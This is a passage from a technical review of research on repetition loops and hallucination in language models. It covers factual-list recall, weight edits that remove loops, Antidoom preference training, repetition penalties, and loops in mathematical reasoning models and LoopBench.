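The researchers asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, for biographies of 183 people and checked each statement against Wikipedia and Google search results. With greedy decoding, the share of supported statements fell from 94.5% in biographies of about 100 words to 90.5% in those of about 500 words. They tested three possible explanations for the drop.

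Zhao and colleagues tested whether early errors lead to later ones by putting false information in the opening sentence and having the model continue. The later sentences were 91.2% accurate, compared with 90.8% after the original opening, so the false opening did not make them less accurate.

Another possibility was that a long preceding text makes the model less accurate. The researchers asked the model for a section on a person's early life, followed by 200 words on their career. Lengthening the first section from about 100 to 400 words lowered the accuracy of the second only from 92.5% to 92.3%.

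The third explanation was that the model runs out of reliable facts about a topic. A test of this compared 400 words on one topic with 200 words on each of two topics. For early life and career, accuracy was 86.0% when the model wrote about one topic at a time and 88.3% when it covered both. The total length was the same, so the difference supports this explanation.

The effect is small, and it concerns false statements in a single model. It supports the first half of the account by Ivgi and colleagues, in which models move from correct facts to hallucinations, but doesn't show that repetition follows. The same method could test that by comparing one list of 24 items with two lists of 12 on different subjects. If length causes the repetition, both outputs should contain about the same amount. If the model repeats itself because it runs out of facts, the shorter lists should contain less.

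### Evidence from newer models

Recent models still have trouble recalling lists of facts. *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) tested 34 models on 9,045 questions with three to ten answers each. Without extended reasoning, the best score was GPT-5.4's 36.5 out of 100. Giving Gemma 4 31B the relevant Wikipedia page raised its score from 16.0 to 80.5, so most of its errors came from failing to recall the facts rather than from difficulty writing lists.

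These questions would be well suited to studying repetition caused by missing knowledge, but the benchmark doesn't measure repetition. Its main score matches each correct answer to at most one item in the model's list and counts any unmatched item as wrong, so a repeated answer can lower the score in the same way as an invented one.

Other studies suggest that stronger models don't always hallucinate more when they reach the limits of their knowledge. *HalluLens* (2025) asked models about things that don't exist and measured how often the models responded as if those things were real. Larger models generally made this mistake less often, and Llama 3.1 405B made it in only 2.28% of cases on one set of invented names. This differs from the FakeQampari result, but that experiment gave models the start of a numbered list to complete, which made it harder for them to decline.

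Models also differ in how they respond to questions about little-known people. In *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), one group of models frequently answered that the person was unknown, while another always wrote a confident biography, even if it was about the wrong person. Neither response would trigger a repetition check.

The closest recent count comes from programming, where Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, gave 17 models 270 requests that no program could satisfy, such as using a software package that doesn't exist. All but one of the models used greedy decoding. In 54% of cases, the models wrote code based on something false or non-existent, or otherwise failed to give a sound answer. They refused in 31%, and in most of the rest they found a legitimate alternative, such as correcting a misspelled package name.

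Confident fabrications with no warning to the user made up 66% of the hallucinations. Only 1.5% were degenerate outputs, which include repeated text, placeholders and missing answers. Degenerate outputs were less than 1% of all responses to the impossible requests, and many of them were long deliberations that ran out of space without looping. Even a perfect loop detector would therefore have missed almost all the hallucinations.

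The study also included 91 similar requests that could be satisfied, a kind of control that TriviaFacts lacks. MiniMax-M3, a reasoning model, ran out of space before answering eight of them, so even failing to finish does not reliably show that a request is impossible. A request for code doesn't require the model to fill 25 numbered slots, so the low rate of repetition may be partly because these models could finish their answers, as well as because of any improvement since 2024.

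## Factual lists in Gemma 4: what remains when loops are removed

Unlike Ivgi and colleagues, Lazaridis and colleagues removed loops from lists that had correct answers left. They did this by editing the weights of four Gemma 4 models. If a loop only hides an answer that the model has, removing the loop should reveal the answer. If the model lacks the knowledge, another failure should replace the loop, such as an invented entry or an output that never ends.

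### Which lists loop

The researchers gave each model eight requests for factual lists. They ran each request with eight random seeds, which fix the random draws, both with and without thinking mode, in which the model reasons in writing before it answers. This gave 128 outputs per model, each up to 1,536 tokens long, generated at temperature 0.7 with no repetition penalty.

The loop detector had a precision of 0.878 and a recall of 0.818 when people audited its decisions. The loops it missed were long blocks of text, often repeated with small changes. Most false alarms were passages in which a model was checking its own list.

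Before any editing, 51 of the 512 outputs looped, and all 51 came from three of the eight requests. The table adds up the results for the four models.

| Request | Items in a full list | Outputs with loops (of 64) |
|---|---|---|
| Modern constellations | 88 | 20 |
| Episodes of *Firefly* | 14 | 18 |
| Episodes of *The Wire* | 60 | 13 |
| Original Pokémon | 151 | 0 |
| US presidents | 47 | 0 |
| Marvel films, 2008–2023 | About 30 | 0 |
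| EU member states | 27 | 0 |
| Noble gases | 6–7 | 0 |

List length doesn't explain this pattern. With thinking off, E4B, the second-smallest model, looped in 7 of 8 runs on the 14 titles of *Firefly*, while no model looped on the 151 Pokémon. Later tests added two control requests, for the 50 US states and the 118 chemical elements. None of the control outputs looped, either in the 128 produced before the edits or the 128 produced after. All but one of the lists of states were complete.

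Missing knowledge is a better explanation, since people have written far more about states and elements than about the episode titles of *Firefly*. But Lazaridis and colleagues did not ask the models about each item separately, so they did not measure which facts the models lacked. The requests also differ in form. The Pokémon request asks for numbers from 001 to 151, and each number may help the model recall one name. An alphabetical list of constellations has no such cue, so a model can skip forty names without breaking the order.

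The results for *The Wire* fit the missing-knowledge explanation less well. The two larger models, 26B and 31B, looped in 13 of 32 runs, while the smaller E2B and E4B never did. The smaller models are unlikely to have known the 60 titles better. They may have written wrong titles without repeating them, in which case a loop monitor would not have detected the failure.

Some of the 20 loops on constellations may also be false alarms. The detector flagged 31B five times on this request. When the researchers gave the same model more space, eight of its flagged outputs contained complete lists. These outputs included notes that no constellation begins with W, X, Y or Z, and the detector counted these notes as repeated entries.

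### Editing the weights

Most of the edits act on individual neurons. An active neuron adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal state, which makes some next tokens more likely and others less likely. Lazaridis and colleagues took a looping output from each model and estimated how much each neuron raised the probability of the token that continued the loop. They then changed the highest-ranked neurons in various ways and checked whether complete outputs still looped.

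In E4B, they set the output of three of the 430,080 neurons to zero. In 31B, they did the same to 1,062 neurons. In E2B, they reversed the effect of one neuron, so that it counteracted the loop, and tripled the effect of another. The 26B model is a mixture of experts: each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. They switched off three of its 3,840 experts.

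They then tested the edits with new seeds on six requests that they had not used to choose the edits. Four were rewordings of the constellation, *Firefly*, *Wire* and Pokémon requests, and two were the controls. The number of outputs that looped fell from 46 to 12 out of 384. In the next table, coverage is the share of the correct items that appeared in a model's lists.

| Model | Loops (of 96) | Outputs that ended on their own (of 96) | Coverage |
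|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | 6 → 1 | 90 → 81 | 79.5% → 69.5% |
| E4B | 18 → 2 | 85 → 87 | 88.2% → 89.3% |
| 26B | 9 → 6 | 50 → 50 | 99.2% → 99.0% |
| 31B | 13 → 3 | 57 → 60 | 90.8% → 91.1% |

The edit to remove loops barely changed coverage in three models and lowered it by ten points in E2B. Coverage should have risen if the loops had been hiding many correct entries. The drop in E2B came mainly from the longer lists of elements and Pokémon with thinking on. In that mode, E2B had no loops to remove in these tests, but the edit still reduced the number of outputs that ended on their own from 44 to 33 out of 48. So the edit did damage that was unrelated to whether loops were hiding answers.

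The coverage scores are weaker evidence of missing knowledge than they appear. They apply only to closed lists and may leave out the two television series, one of which caused most of E4B's loops. Across all six requests with thinking on, E4B's lists gained an average of 3.4 distinct items and 31B's gained 5.0. The models therefore replaced the repeated text with new items, but these counts include invented titles as well as correct ones.

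### Why the edits don't identify a cause

For E2B, reversing a single neuron removed all 13 loops from the original tests, whose outputs were used to design the edit. On the new requests, the same edit stopped five of the six loops but caused three new ones, leaving four.

In one of E2B's constellation loops, the model repeated "Scorpius" and gave the name's first token, "Scor", a probability of 0.99997. Lazaridis and colleagues traced this probability to three consecutive layers. Switching off one component in any of these layers lowered it to 0.017 or less. But permanent edits to the layers did not solve the problem, and in one case the model began repeating a different constellation. The neuron they eventually reversed is a few layers earlier and changes the probability at any one position by less than 0.0001. They think its small effect accumulates over hundreds of tokens.

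Switching off the three strongest neurons in that earlier layer had a similar result. Loops fell from 13 to 4, and the four outputs that still looped repeated other constellations. Which name the model repeats therefore seems to matter little, and this fits both explanations.

The ranking of neurons also changed from loop to loop. The researchers repeated the analysis on six loops from each of E4B and 31B, and the layer with the strongest effect was never the one they had edited. For two loops on the same request, the overlap between the top 100 neurons averaged about 10% in E4B and 20% in 31B.

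As a control, the researchers made five random edits to each model, each changing the same number of neurons or experts in the same layers as the chosen edit. The chosen edit left fewer loops than any of the random ones for E4B in both modes, for E2B with thinking off and for 31B with thinking on. For 26B, and for E2B with thinking on, some random edits did as well or better. Lazaridis and colleagues conclude that they have not found a general "loop circuit". Their edits can break loops but don't explain why the loops began.

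### Endless self-correction

The results changed when the researchers raised the length limit to about 4,000 or 8,000 tokens. E2B and E4B still looped very little after editing, but the two larger models often failed differently, correcting themselves until they reached the limit. In one output, 31B kept returning to the sixth episode of *The Wire*, called it "The Detail" (the title of the second episode), rejected that title and wrote "I am looping". This semantic loop resembles the circular reasoning that Duan and colleagues studied.

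This table covers the three requests that caused loops, with thinking on. Each row counts 48 outputs, and "loops" are outputs that ran to the length limit.

| Model | Repetition penalty | Loops | Endless self-correction | Ended on their own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26B, original | None | 17 | 17 | 14 |
| 26B, edited | None | 10 | 29 | 9 |
| 31B, original | None | 26 | 6 | 16 |
| 31B, edited | None | 12 | 26 | 10 |
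| 26B, original | 1.15 | 13 | 6 | 29 |
| 26B, edited | 1.15 | 14 | 2 | 32 |
| 31B, original | 1.15 | 13 | 17 | 18 |
| 31B, edited | 1.15 | 7 | 19 | 22 |

Without a penalty, the edits cut the number of loops by about half, but fewer outputs reached an end because endless self-correction increased by more than the loops decreased. The missing-knowledge explanation predicts something like this, since a model that can't recall a title still can't recall it after an edit. Lazaridis and colleagues say the result is consistent with gaps in factual knowledge, but caution that their experiments don't establish the exact cause.

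Their own results justify that caution. At the 4,000-token limit, the original 31B model wrote a complete list of the 88 constellations in 5 of 8 runs, while the edited model did so in 1 of 8. The original model checked its list letter by letter before answering. The edit usually removed this step, and the model then corrected itself endlessly. The model had the knowledge for that list, so the edit must have at least partly caused the new failure.

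The penalty of 1.15 added no facts, but with it the number of outputs from the original 26B model that ended on their own rose from 14 to 29. This also suggests that a model that fails to finish a list may be able to finish it under other settings. These figures count all finished outputs, whether or not they are correct, so some of the finished lists may contain wrong titles.

### What a strong repetition penalty does to code

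A mild repetition penalty helped these models finish, but a stronger one can make a model write nonsense. The penalty acts on logits, which are the raw scores that a model gives to each token before converting them to probabilities. If r is the penalty and z is the logit of a token that the text already contains, the new logit is

z / r if z is positive, and z × r if z is negative.

Suppose the right next command in a program is one that the program has already used. It has a logit of 20 and the best unused alternative has a logit of 16, so the right command is about 55 times as likely. A penalty of 1.15 lowers its logit to 17.4, and it is still four times as likely as the alternative. A penalty of 1.30 lowers it to 15.4, and the wrong alternative becomes almost twice as likely as the right command.

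Lazaridis and colleagues measured the effect by running one request for a long Rust program with 30 seeds. With no penalty, and with a penalty of 1.15, all 30 of E4B's outputs passed their check for invented commands and broken syntax. With a penalty of 1.30, 22 of the 30 ran to the length limit, and at least 20 of those contained invented commands, invented names or text that was not valid Rust. The same setting also caused errors in ordinary English, and the model's refusals sometimes read "I cannot help with thus".

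E4B used the right commands correctly without the penalty, so its inventions were hallucinations caused by a decoding setting, not by missing knowledge. The larger 31B model wrote sound code at all three settings, perhaps because its gap in probability between the correct command and the alternatives is larger. The test used only one request, so a penalty of 1.15 may still cause harm on other tasks.

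### Retraining the token that starts a loop

Liquid AI published a different remedy, called Antidoom, in July 2026. It leaves the repeated text alone and retrains only the choice of token at the point where the model starts to repeat itself. The method has four main steps:

1. Let the model answer many prompts at low temperature and collect the outputs that loop.
2. Find the first token of the first repetition. This is the rejected token.
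3. Take up to 20 other tokens that the model itself considered plausible at that position. These are the chosen tokens.
4. Train the model to prefer the chosen tokens there, while keeping its other predictions almost unchanged.

The training algorithm, Final Token Preference Optimization, comes from *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025), a paper on overused phrases. In its example, a story begins "Once upon a time, Princess", and the model is about to write "Elara", a name that language models use far too often. The training favours "Madelyne", "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde" over "Elara". Offering several alternatives keeps the model from replacing one overused name with another.

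The Jais Team at the Institute of Foundation Models, which used Antidoom on its own models, gives the exact objective in *Jais 3* (2026). For each chosen token, let Δ be its logit minus the logit of the rejected token. The loss for that token is

w × ln(1 + e^(2 − Δ)), where w = (2 − Δ)/2, limited to the range from 0 to 1.

The loss is about 3.05 when the chosen token's logit is 1 below the rejected token's, and 0.66 when it is 1 above. It reaches zero once the chosen token's logit is 2 above, which makes that token about 7.4 times as likely as the rejected one. A second part of the objective penalises changes to the logits of all other tokens.

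Liquid AI usually stops training when only about 35% of the chosen tokens have become more likely than the rejected token that starts the loop. This can be enough because greedy decoding avoids the rejected token whenever one of the alternatives is the most likely token.

On hard mathematics and coding prompts, this small change reduced the share of looping outputs from 10.2% to 1.4% in an early version of LFM2.5-2.6B, one of the company's own models. In Qwen3.5-4B, from another developer, the share fell from 22.9% with greedy decoding to 1%. Benchmark scores rose for both models.

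These results favour the artifact explanation. The training pairs contain no facts or worked solutions, and every alternative comes from the model's own predictions. If the models now solve more problems, they could presumably have solved them before without the loops. Among the most common tokens at the start of a loop were " the", " So", "Alternatively" and "Wait", which have little to do with the subject of the question.

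The effect of temperature supports the same conclusion. Before the training, LFM2.5-2.6B scored better as the temperature rose and loops became rarer. Afterwards, both models did best at low temperatures and worse near 1. Liquid AI infers that high temperatures had helped mainly by preventing loops.

The company has an interest in its method's success, and it attributes the higher scores "entirely" to reduced looping without a test that rules out other effects. But *Jais 3* provides outside evidence from six models with 0.9 to 375 billion parameters, whose average loop rate fell from 13.8% to 1.2% after the Jais Team applied Antidoom. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the average Arabic benchmark score rose by about two points.

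The Jais models also show that further training can make loops more common. The average loop rate rose from 8.2% to 13.8% after supervised fine-tuning, with increases in all six models. After fine-tuning, the smallest model looped in 31.1% of outputs and the largest in 5.4%, as the missing-knowledge explanation would predict. The Jais Team measured these rates with Liquid AI's detector, which had also selected the training examples and which tends to miss lists that end up repeating one answer.

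### Outputs that stop looping but don't finish

Lazaridis and colleagues tested Antidoom themselves on Qwen3.5-4B, using 400 prompts that were not used in training, and compared it with an edit that reversed 100 neurons. Outputs were limited to 4,000 tokens, and the temperature was 0.01, which is almost greedy decoding. The loop counts in the table come from Liquid AI's detector.

| Version of Qwen3.5-4B | Outputs with loops (of 400) | Outputs that ended on their own (of 400) |
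|---|---|---|
| Original | 181 | 95 |
| 100 neurons reversed | 104 | 166 |
| Antidoom, stopped early | 0 | 189 |

Antidoom removed the loop from all 181 outputs, and the researchers' own detector found no loops either. But only 68 outputs ended on their own, and the other 113 still ran to the length limit. Some of these may have been making progress and needed a higher limit. Others may have contained endless self-corrections that never repeated exact text.

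This result is compatible with Liquid AI's. Benchmark scores can rise if 68 formerly looping answers now finish, even though most of the formerly looping outputs still don't. The loop was preventing the model from finishing those 68, although the researchers did not check whether the answers were correct. The other 113 are not evidence of missing knowledge, because 4,000 tokens is a short limit for a model that reasons at length.

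Benchmark scores didn't closely follow the number of loops, which casts some doubt on Liquid AI's claim that less looping explains the whole gain. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the original model scored 88.2% and the Antidoom version 89.8%. The version with 100 reversed neurons scored 95.2%, though it still looped far more often than the Antidoom version.

Training meant to change one choice can damage the rest of the model if it goes too far. When Lazaridis and colleagues ran the same training through all the examples instead of stopping early, 26 of the 400 outputs looped and the GSM8K score fell sharply to 15.4%.

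Antidoom also failed to help with the factual lists. In Gemma 4 E4B, 18 of 96 outputs looped before the training and 18 looped after it, because the training stopped four loops and caused four new ones. This may be because a model can often reach the answer to a mathematics problem by another route, but can't work out an episode title it doesn't know. The method may also have had too few examples, since E4B had produced only 2,080 training pairs, compared with 20,000 for Qwen.

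### When a loop hides an answer

A direct test must establish what a model can do without the loop. *A Bias in Disguise* (Syed, 2026) makes this comparison for Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model that loops on almost every mathematics problem when thinking mode is on. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, it finished its reasoning on only one or two of 500 problems and scored 15.4%. With thinking off, it scored 41.0%, so it could solve many more problems than its looping outputs suggested.

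Syed then trained between 140 and 139,750 of the model's 873 million weights on the model's own correct answers to other problems. With thinking on, the score rose to between 39.0% and 45.5%, roughly what the original had achieved with thinking off. With thinking off, the edited models scored no better than the original, so the training had mainly stopped the loops and added little or no skill.

Syed also gave the original model finished reasoning that an edited model had written. In 94% of cases, the original model assigned a probability above 50% to ending its reasoning at the same point. This suggests that it could identify where to stop but had difficulty reaching that point by itself.

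The choice of weights mattered only when few were trained. Training 1,398 randomly chosen weights had almost no effect, but training 139,750 random weights worked as well as training the best ones. Like the random edits to Gemma, this result makes it hard to argue that the chosen weights were the source of the loops.

In *Tree-Ising*, Salloum and Ali (2026) multiplied selected weights by simple factors such as −1, 2 or ½. This edit weakens a pattern of internal activity typical of loops and strengthens one typical of a model about to conclude. With a limit of 32,768 tokens, Qwen3.5-0.8B solved 54.6% of the same 500 problems after the edit, up from 7.9% in an earlier evaluation. A similar edit raised the larger Qwen3.5-2B from 21.6% to 69.4% on GSM8K.

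Stopping the loops also exposed many wrong answers. In a test with the same 32,768-token limit, one of Syed's edited models finished 87.6% of its answers, but only 52.2% of the finished answers were correct. The original model had looped both on problems it could solve and on problems it couldn't, so looping was almost useless for telling them apart.

In *Reasoning Again with a Quarter of the Experts*, Jha (2026) deleted three-quarters of the experts from a reasoning model with 122 billion parameters and tested it on 120 programming problems. The full model, stored at the same numerical precision, solved 107 and never looped until it hit the length limit. The reduced model solved 71 and looped to the limit on 44. This is some of the best evidence that lost ability can lead to loops, although deleting so much of a network also disrupts it in ways that have little to do with knowledge.

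Even here, the reduced model could solve some of the problems on which it looped. It solved 89 of another 130 problems at the first attempt. When Jha stopped each reply as soon as it began to loop and sampled a new one, allowing up to three attempts, the number solved rose to 104.

Jha also tried an edit to four attention heads, inspired by the Gemma work. It raised the number of problems solved from 71 to 81 on the set used to design it, but lowered it from 74 to 68 on 124 new problems. A presence penalty raised the number solved from 71 to 86 on the first set and from 74 to 80 on the second, though the second gain was small enough to be due to chance. The penalty had to cover the last 20,480 tokens because many repeated blocks were longer than the 64 tokens the software checks by default.

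After three attempts with this penalty, 9 of the 130 problems still ended in a loop. Another 16 ended in a finished but wrong answer, which no loop detector would catch.

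## Mathematics and logic: loops in reasoning models

Reasoning models restate the problem, check earlier steps and start again many times before they answer. These habits help with hard problems, but they also give a model plenty of its own text to copy. Mathematics is useful for studying the resulting loops because each answer is either right or wrong and researchers can measure how hard a problem is for a particular model.

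### Loops on competition problems

In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025), Pipis, Garg and colleagues tested nine open reasoning models on 60 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for high-school students. They generated 20 answers to each problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, with a limit of 30,000 tokens per answer and no repetition penalty. They counted an answer as a loop if any sequence of 30 tokens appeared in it at least 20 times.

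Several of the models are "students", which their developers trained to imitate the written reasoning of a stronger "teacher", a process called distillation. The two OpenThinker3 models, for example, are students of QwQ-32B. The table gives the results at temperature 0.

| Model | Answers with loops |
|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% |
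| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 54% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B (the teacher of OpenThinker3) | 4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45% |

Within each family, smaller models looped more. The smaller OpenThinker3 model looped about seven times as often as its teacher. If it had learned to reproduce its teacher's reasoning perfectly, it would have looped just as rarely, so Pipis and colleagues conclude that errors in learning are a key cause of loops.

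They also compared the five hardest and five easiest of the 15 problems in each contest paper, ranked for each model by its accuracy at temperature 0.8. At temperature 0, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its answers to the hard problems and 13% of its answers to the easy ones. Measuring difficulty at temperature 0 would have made problems look hard just because they caused loops, so using a higher temperature was sensible.

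The comparison does not separate the effect of difficulty from that of length. Hard problems usually need more working, which gives a model more chances to loop. Greedy decoding also gives much the same answer each time, so the percentages depend mostly on 20 hard and 20 easy problems, not on hundreds of independent answers.

The two Phi-4 models looped more on easy problems. Many of their loops began after they had solved the problem, when they started to present the answer and then endlessly repeated phrases such as "We'll produce answer in plain text." They reached this point more often on easy problems because they solved more of them.

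The instruction-tuned versions of Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which weren't trained to write long reasoning, barely looped, even though such models are usually worse at complex reasoning. Pipis and colleagues suggest that reasoning models loop more because their training text contains more restating and backtracking.

### How a hard step leads to repetition

To explain why a weak student loops when its teacher doesn't, Pipis and colleagues describe a choice between a hard step and an easy one. At some point in its reasoning, the teacher takes a hard step that makes progress with probability 1 − p, or an easy one, such as restating a fact, with probability p. The correct hard step depends on the problem, and there are n equally common possibilities. The student can't distinguish between these cases, so it has to use the same probabilities for every problem.

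Let q₀ be the student's probability for the easy action and qᵢ its probability for the ith hard step. Training minimises the average loss

−p ln q₀ − ((1 − p)/n) Σ ln qᵢ

where the probabilities must add up to 1. The minimum is at q₀ = p and qᵢ = (1 − p)/n. The student therefore learns the correct probability for the easy action, but divides the rest equally among all the steps it can't tell apart.

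Suppose the student gives the easy action a probability of 0.3 and splits the remaining 0.7 evenly among five possible steps it cannot tell apart. Each step gets 0.14, so greedy decoding chooses the easy action. If that action barely changes the model's position, the model will choose it again and loop. A model that could identify the right step would give it the full 0.7 and choose it instead. If the student cannot tell only two steps apart, each gets 0.35, which is more than 0.3, and greedy decoding no longer repeats the easy action.

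Greedy decoding repeats when n, the number of confusable steps, is greater than (1 − p)/p, where p is the probability of restating an earlier step. Three confusable steps are enough when p is 0.3, but it takes ten when p is 0.1. A model trained on text with little restating can therefore lack the same knowledge of the right step without looping, which may be why many instruction-tuned models loop so little.

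The calculation also shows how missing knowledge can cause errors without loops. A student that confuses two steps moves on, but it chooses the right one only half the time. If it confuses five steps and samples at temperature 1, it repeats itself 30% of the time, takes the right step 14% of the time and a wrong one 56% of the time.

### A test on small graphs

Pipis and colleagues tested this explanation by training small transformers to find routes through graphs. Each graph has a start node connected to a central root node, which has five branches. The model has to reach the end of one particular branch. The only difficult choice is at the root, because every other node has a single way forward. In the training examples, each move goes one step closer to the goal with probability 0.7 and jumps back to the start with probability 0.3.

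A model that learned these probabilities perfectly would go straight to the goal under greedy decoding. On graphs with long branches, the trained model tended to go back and forth between the start and the root. It reached the goal in only 5.5% of tests, compared with the 20% expected from choosing a branch at random. On graphs with shorter branches, where the right choice is easier to learn, it reached the goal almost every time without looping.

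The researchers also trained networks of different sizes on graphs with short branches. With greedy decoding, a 12-layer network never went back from the root to the start, while a two-layer network did so about 10 times per test on average and a one-layer network about 53 times. The task and decoding stayed the same while the model's ability to learn the task changed, which is close to the experiment missing from the research on open-ended text. The result is good evidence that weak learning can cause loops, though these networks are far simpler than a language model.

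The researchers also tested self-reinforcement by replacing one training example in a thousand with a walk that went back and forth between the start and the root. The trained model's probability of jumping back to the start then rose towards 1 as a loop continued, which did not happen without those examples. Even a little repetition in the training data can therefore teach a model to continue a loop once it has started, much as Li and colleagues argued for ordinary text.

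### Loops without a hard step

In another version of the task, the training walks chose a branch at random, followed it to the end and started again if it was the wrong one. The model therefore only had to keep trying different branches until it found the right one. Yet under greedy decoding, it took its most-visited branch about 12 times per test on average and reached the goal only 44% of the time.

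The cause was a slight imbalance in the probabilities the model had learned. Each branch should have had a probability of 0.20, but the trained model might give one of them 0.25, and the same branch tended to stay ahead on later visits, so greedy decoding kept choosing it. At every higher temperature tested, accuracy rose to about 99%.

Pipis and colleagues call these "temporally correlated errors". The model's first choice was the same on 80% of consecutive visits to the root, and its second choice was the same on 60%. Greedy decoding never follows the second choice, so the model is not just copying its last move. Training on walks that slightly favoured untried branches removed the loops completely.

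The two mechanisms can also work together. In a graph with ten branches, the training walks took the right branch half the time and each of four wrong branches with probability 0.125. Once the model has tried one of these wrong branches and returned, it can recognise that branch and correctly give it a probability of 0.125. If it can't tell the other nine apart, it has to divide the remaining 0.875 equally among them, which gives each about 0.097. Greedy decoding would then return to the branch that just failed. This may help explain why a reasoning model can notice a mistake and then make it again.

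An earlier version of the paper gives different figures for these graph experiments. Taehyun Kim, who was not an author, pointed out a fault in the models' training. Pipis and colleagues then retrained the affected models, but their main conclusions stayed the same.

### Giving the teacher the student's text

If a student model loops because it has learned too little, its teacher should be able to continue from the same text without looping. Pipis and colleagues tested this on two AIME problems that had made OpenThinker3-1.5B loop.

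In one problem, the letters A to L are randomly paired to form six two-letter words, each with its letters in alphabetical order. The six words are then listed alphabetically, and the task is to find the probability that the last one contains G. The student counted the possible pairings correctly, then repeatedly restated that the letters in each word are in alphabetical order. The researchers cut its text just before the final loop and had both models continue from there five times each, with greedy decoding. The student looped every time. The teacher never looped, and it produced two distinct continuations, one that reached the right answer and one that missed a case.

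They then sampled 50 continuations from each model at temperature 0.7 and used OpenAI's GPT-5 to check each one for at least one of the key insights. GPT-5 found a key insight in 34 of the teacher's continuations and 1 of the student's. At temperature 1, the numbers were 32 and 8. Both models had the same text to copy from and the same decoding settings, so the difference came from what they had learned. This is strong evidence for the missing-knowledge explanation, but it comes from a single problem.

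The other problem asks how many eight-digit numbers that use each digit from 1 to 8 once are divisible by 22. The student made a mistake, reached a contradiction, and repeated the same argument several times. All five of the teacher's greedy continuations from the contradiction corrected the mistake and eventually solved the problem. When the student continued from the same point, it also escaped the loop after a few more rounds, but then entered another one while looking for sets of three digits that add up to 17, repeatedly listing sets it had already found.

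The teacher looped there too, in all five of its greedy continuations. It had solved the whole problem from an earlier point in the same text, so it must have been able to list three digits that add up to 17. Pipis and colleagues suggest that the student's confused text led the teacher into the loop. The student had already written down all three possible sets, and only needed to count them and move on. At temperature 0.7, 34 of the teacher's 50 continuations made progress, compared with 10 of the student's. Of the two loops in this answer, only the first shows a clear difference in ability.

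### What a higher temperature repairs

On the AIME problems, raising the temperature removed most of the loops, but the students still wrote much longer answers than their teacher. The graph experiments suggest why. Pipis and colleagues repeated the long-branch task with training walks that sometimes explored wrong branches. The model almost never reached the goal with greedy decoding, but reached it 72% of the time at temperature 1. Sampling gave the model more chances to find the right branch, but the model still gave that branch too little probability, so its walks had an average length of 67, compared with 25 for a perfect learner.

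When the model had learned the probabilities almost correctly, as in the task with no hard choice, its walks at temperature 1 were no longer than the training walks. A higher temperature therefore works well against small learning errors, but it only hides the effects of large ones.

Loops that begin with a hard step thus result from both weak learning and decoding. The model never looped on graphs with short branches, even under greedy decoding, because it had learned the right choice. On graphs with long branches, it looped far less at higher temperatures, even though it still hadn't learned the right choice. A loop at temperature 0 is therefore some evidence that a step was hard for the model, but the absence of loops at temperature 1 is little evidence that the steps were easy.

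Results from a larger set of problems fit this account. *Speculative Acceptance Does Not Decay with Position* (2026) reports that an R1-Distill model wrote runaway answers of at least 16,000 tokens, close to its limit, on 46 of 500 problems with greedy decoding and on 16 with sampling. Eight problems were in both groups. Chance alone would have produced an overlap of one or two, so some problems tend to cause runaway answers. But the other 38 of the 46 did not cause one when the model sampled. Every runaway answer was wrong, as expected, since most hit the token limit.

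A repetition penalty can also stop loops, but it can hurt performance in mathematics, where a model often has to copy earlier expressions. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* reports that Weidmann and colleagues' penalty, which grows with the length of the copied text, lowered reasoning accuracy by up to 14.2 percentage points. A version that grew with the number of repetitions kept the original accuracy, and only 1 of 1,800 structured outputs still looped to the limit.

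### LoopBench: repeated digits and repeated statements

Duan and colleagues built LoopBench, a set of 700 tasks meant to provoke loops. In three of its seven types of task, the model must compute hundreds of digits using long division, square roots or Newton's method, which repeatedly improves an estimate of a root. The other four types are puzzles about liars and truth-tellers, logical paradoxes, route planning, and the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks between rods. The prompts include an instruction to write out every step.

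The benchmark distinguishes numerical loops, in which the same digits recur for more than 500 tokens, from statement loops, in which the model repeats one or more sentences. The table shows the range of loop rates across models of each type. The open models ran at temperature 0.6 with a repetition penalty of 1.1, and the closed models used their default settings.

| Type of model | Numerical loops | Statement loops | Either kind on AIME 2025 |
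|---|---|---|---|
| Open reasoning models (12) | 9–30% | 4–45% | 0–10% |
| Open base models (3) | 14–21% | 0–2% | 0–3% |
| Open instruction-tuned models (5) | 18–25% | 0–3% | 0–3% |
| Closed models (12 configurations) | 4–19% | 0–5% | 0–3% |

All types of model produced numerical loops, but statement loops were common only in open reasoning models. This fits Pipis and colleagues' suggestion that reasoning models learn from their training text to restate and backtrack.

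Difficulty alone did not cause many loops. Loop rates were low on AIME 2025 and never above 7.5% on 200 graduate-level questions from another benchmark, SuperGPQA. Duan and colleagues don't report accuracy, but such questions are very hard, and the models presumably got many of them wrong without looping. LoopBench tasks, by contrast, require long, repetitive working.

Some tasks printed in the paper have flaws that affect how to interpret a loop. One task is to compute the square root of 99,980,001 to 700 decimal places. The root is exactly 9,999, so the correct answer ends in 700 zeros. If a model writes one digit per token, the detection rule would count this correct answer as a loop.

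In another task, the model must find a route through a four-dimensional grid from (0, 0, 0, 0) to (9, 9, 9, 9). Apart from the start and the goal, the route can't include any point whose coordinates add up to a multiple of 3. Each move changes one coordinate by 1, so the sum also changes by 1, and every route must pass through a forbidden point with a sum of 3. The task therefore has no solution, and a model could fail to find a route however much it knew.

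In one of the paper's examples of a statement loop, Qwen3-32B had already solved the puzzle. Twelve people each make a claim about the others, and the task is to work out who is lying. The model found two valid answers. In one, A, D, F, G and I tell the truth, and in the other, B, C, G and L do. But it treated the puzzle as having only one solution, concluded that it had made a mistake, and repeated the same paragraph of doubt. It could have avoided the loop by accepting its result, without any more knowledge of logic.

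When gpt-oss-20B divided 1 by 193, it worked through 192 steps and correctly found that the digits repeat from there. It then fell into a loop of wrong digits while writing out the result, so a model can loop in its final answer even after reasoning correctly.

### From an impasse to a fixed pattern of attention

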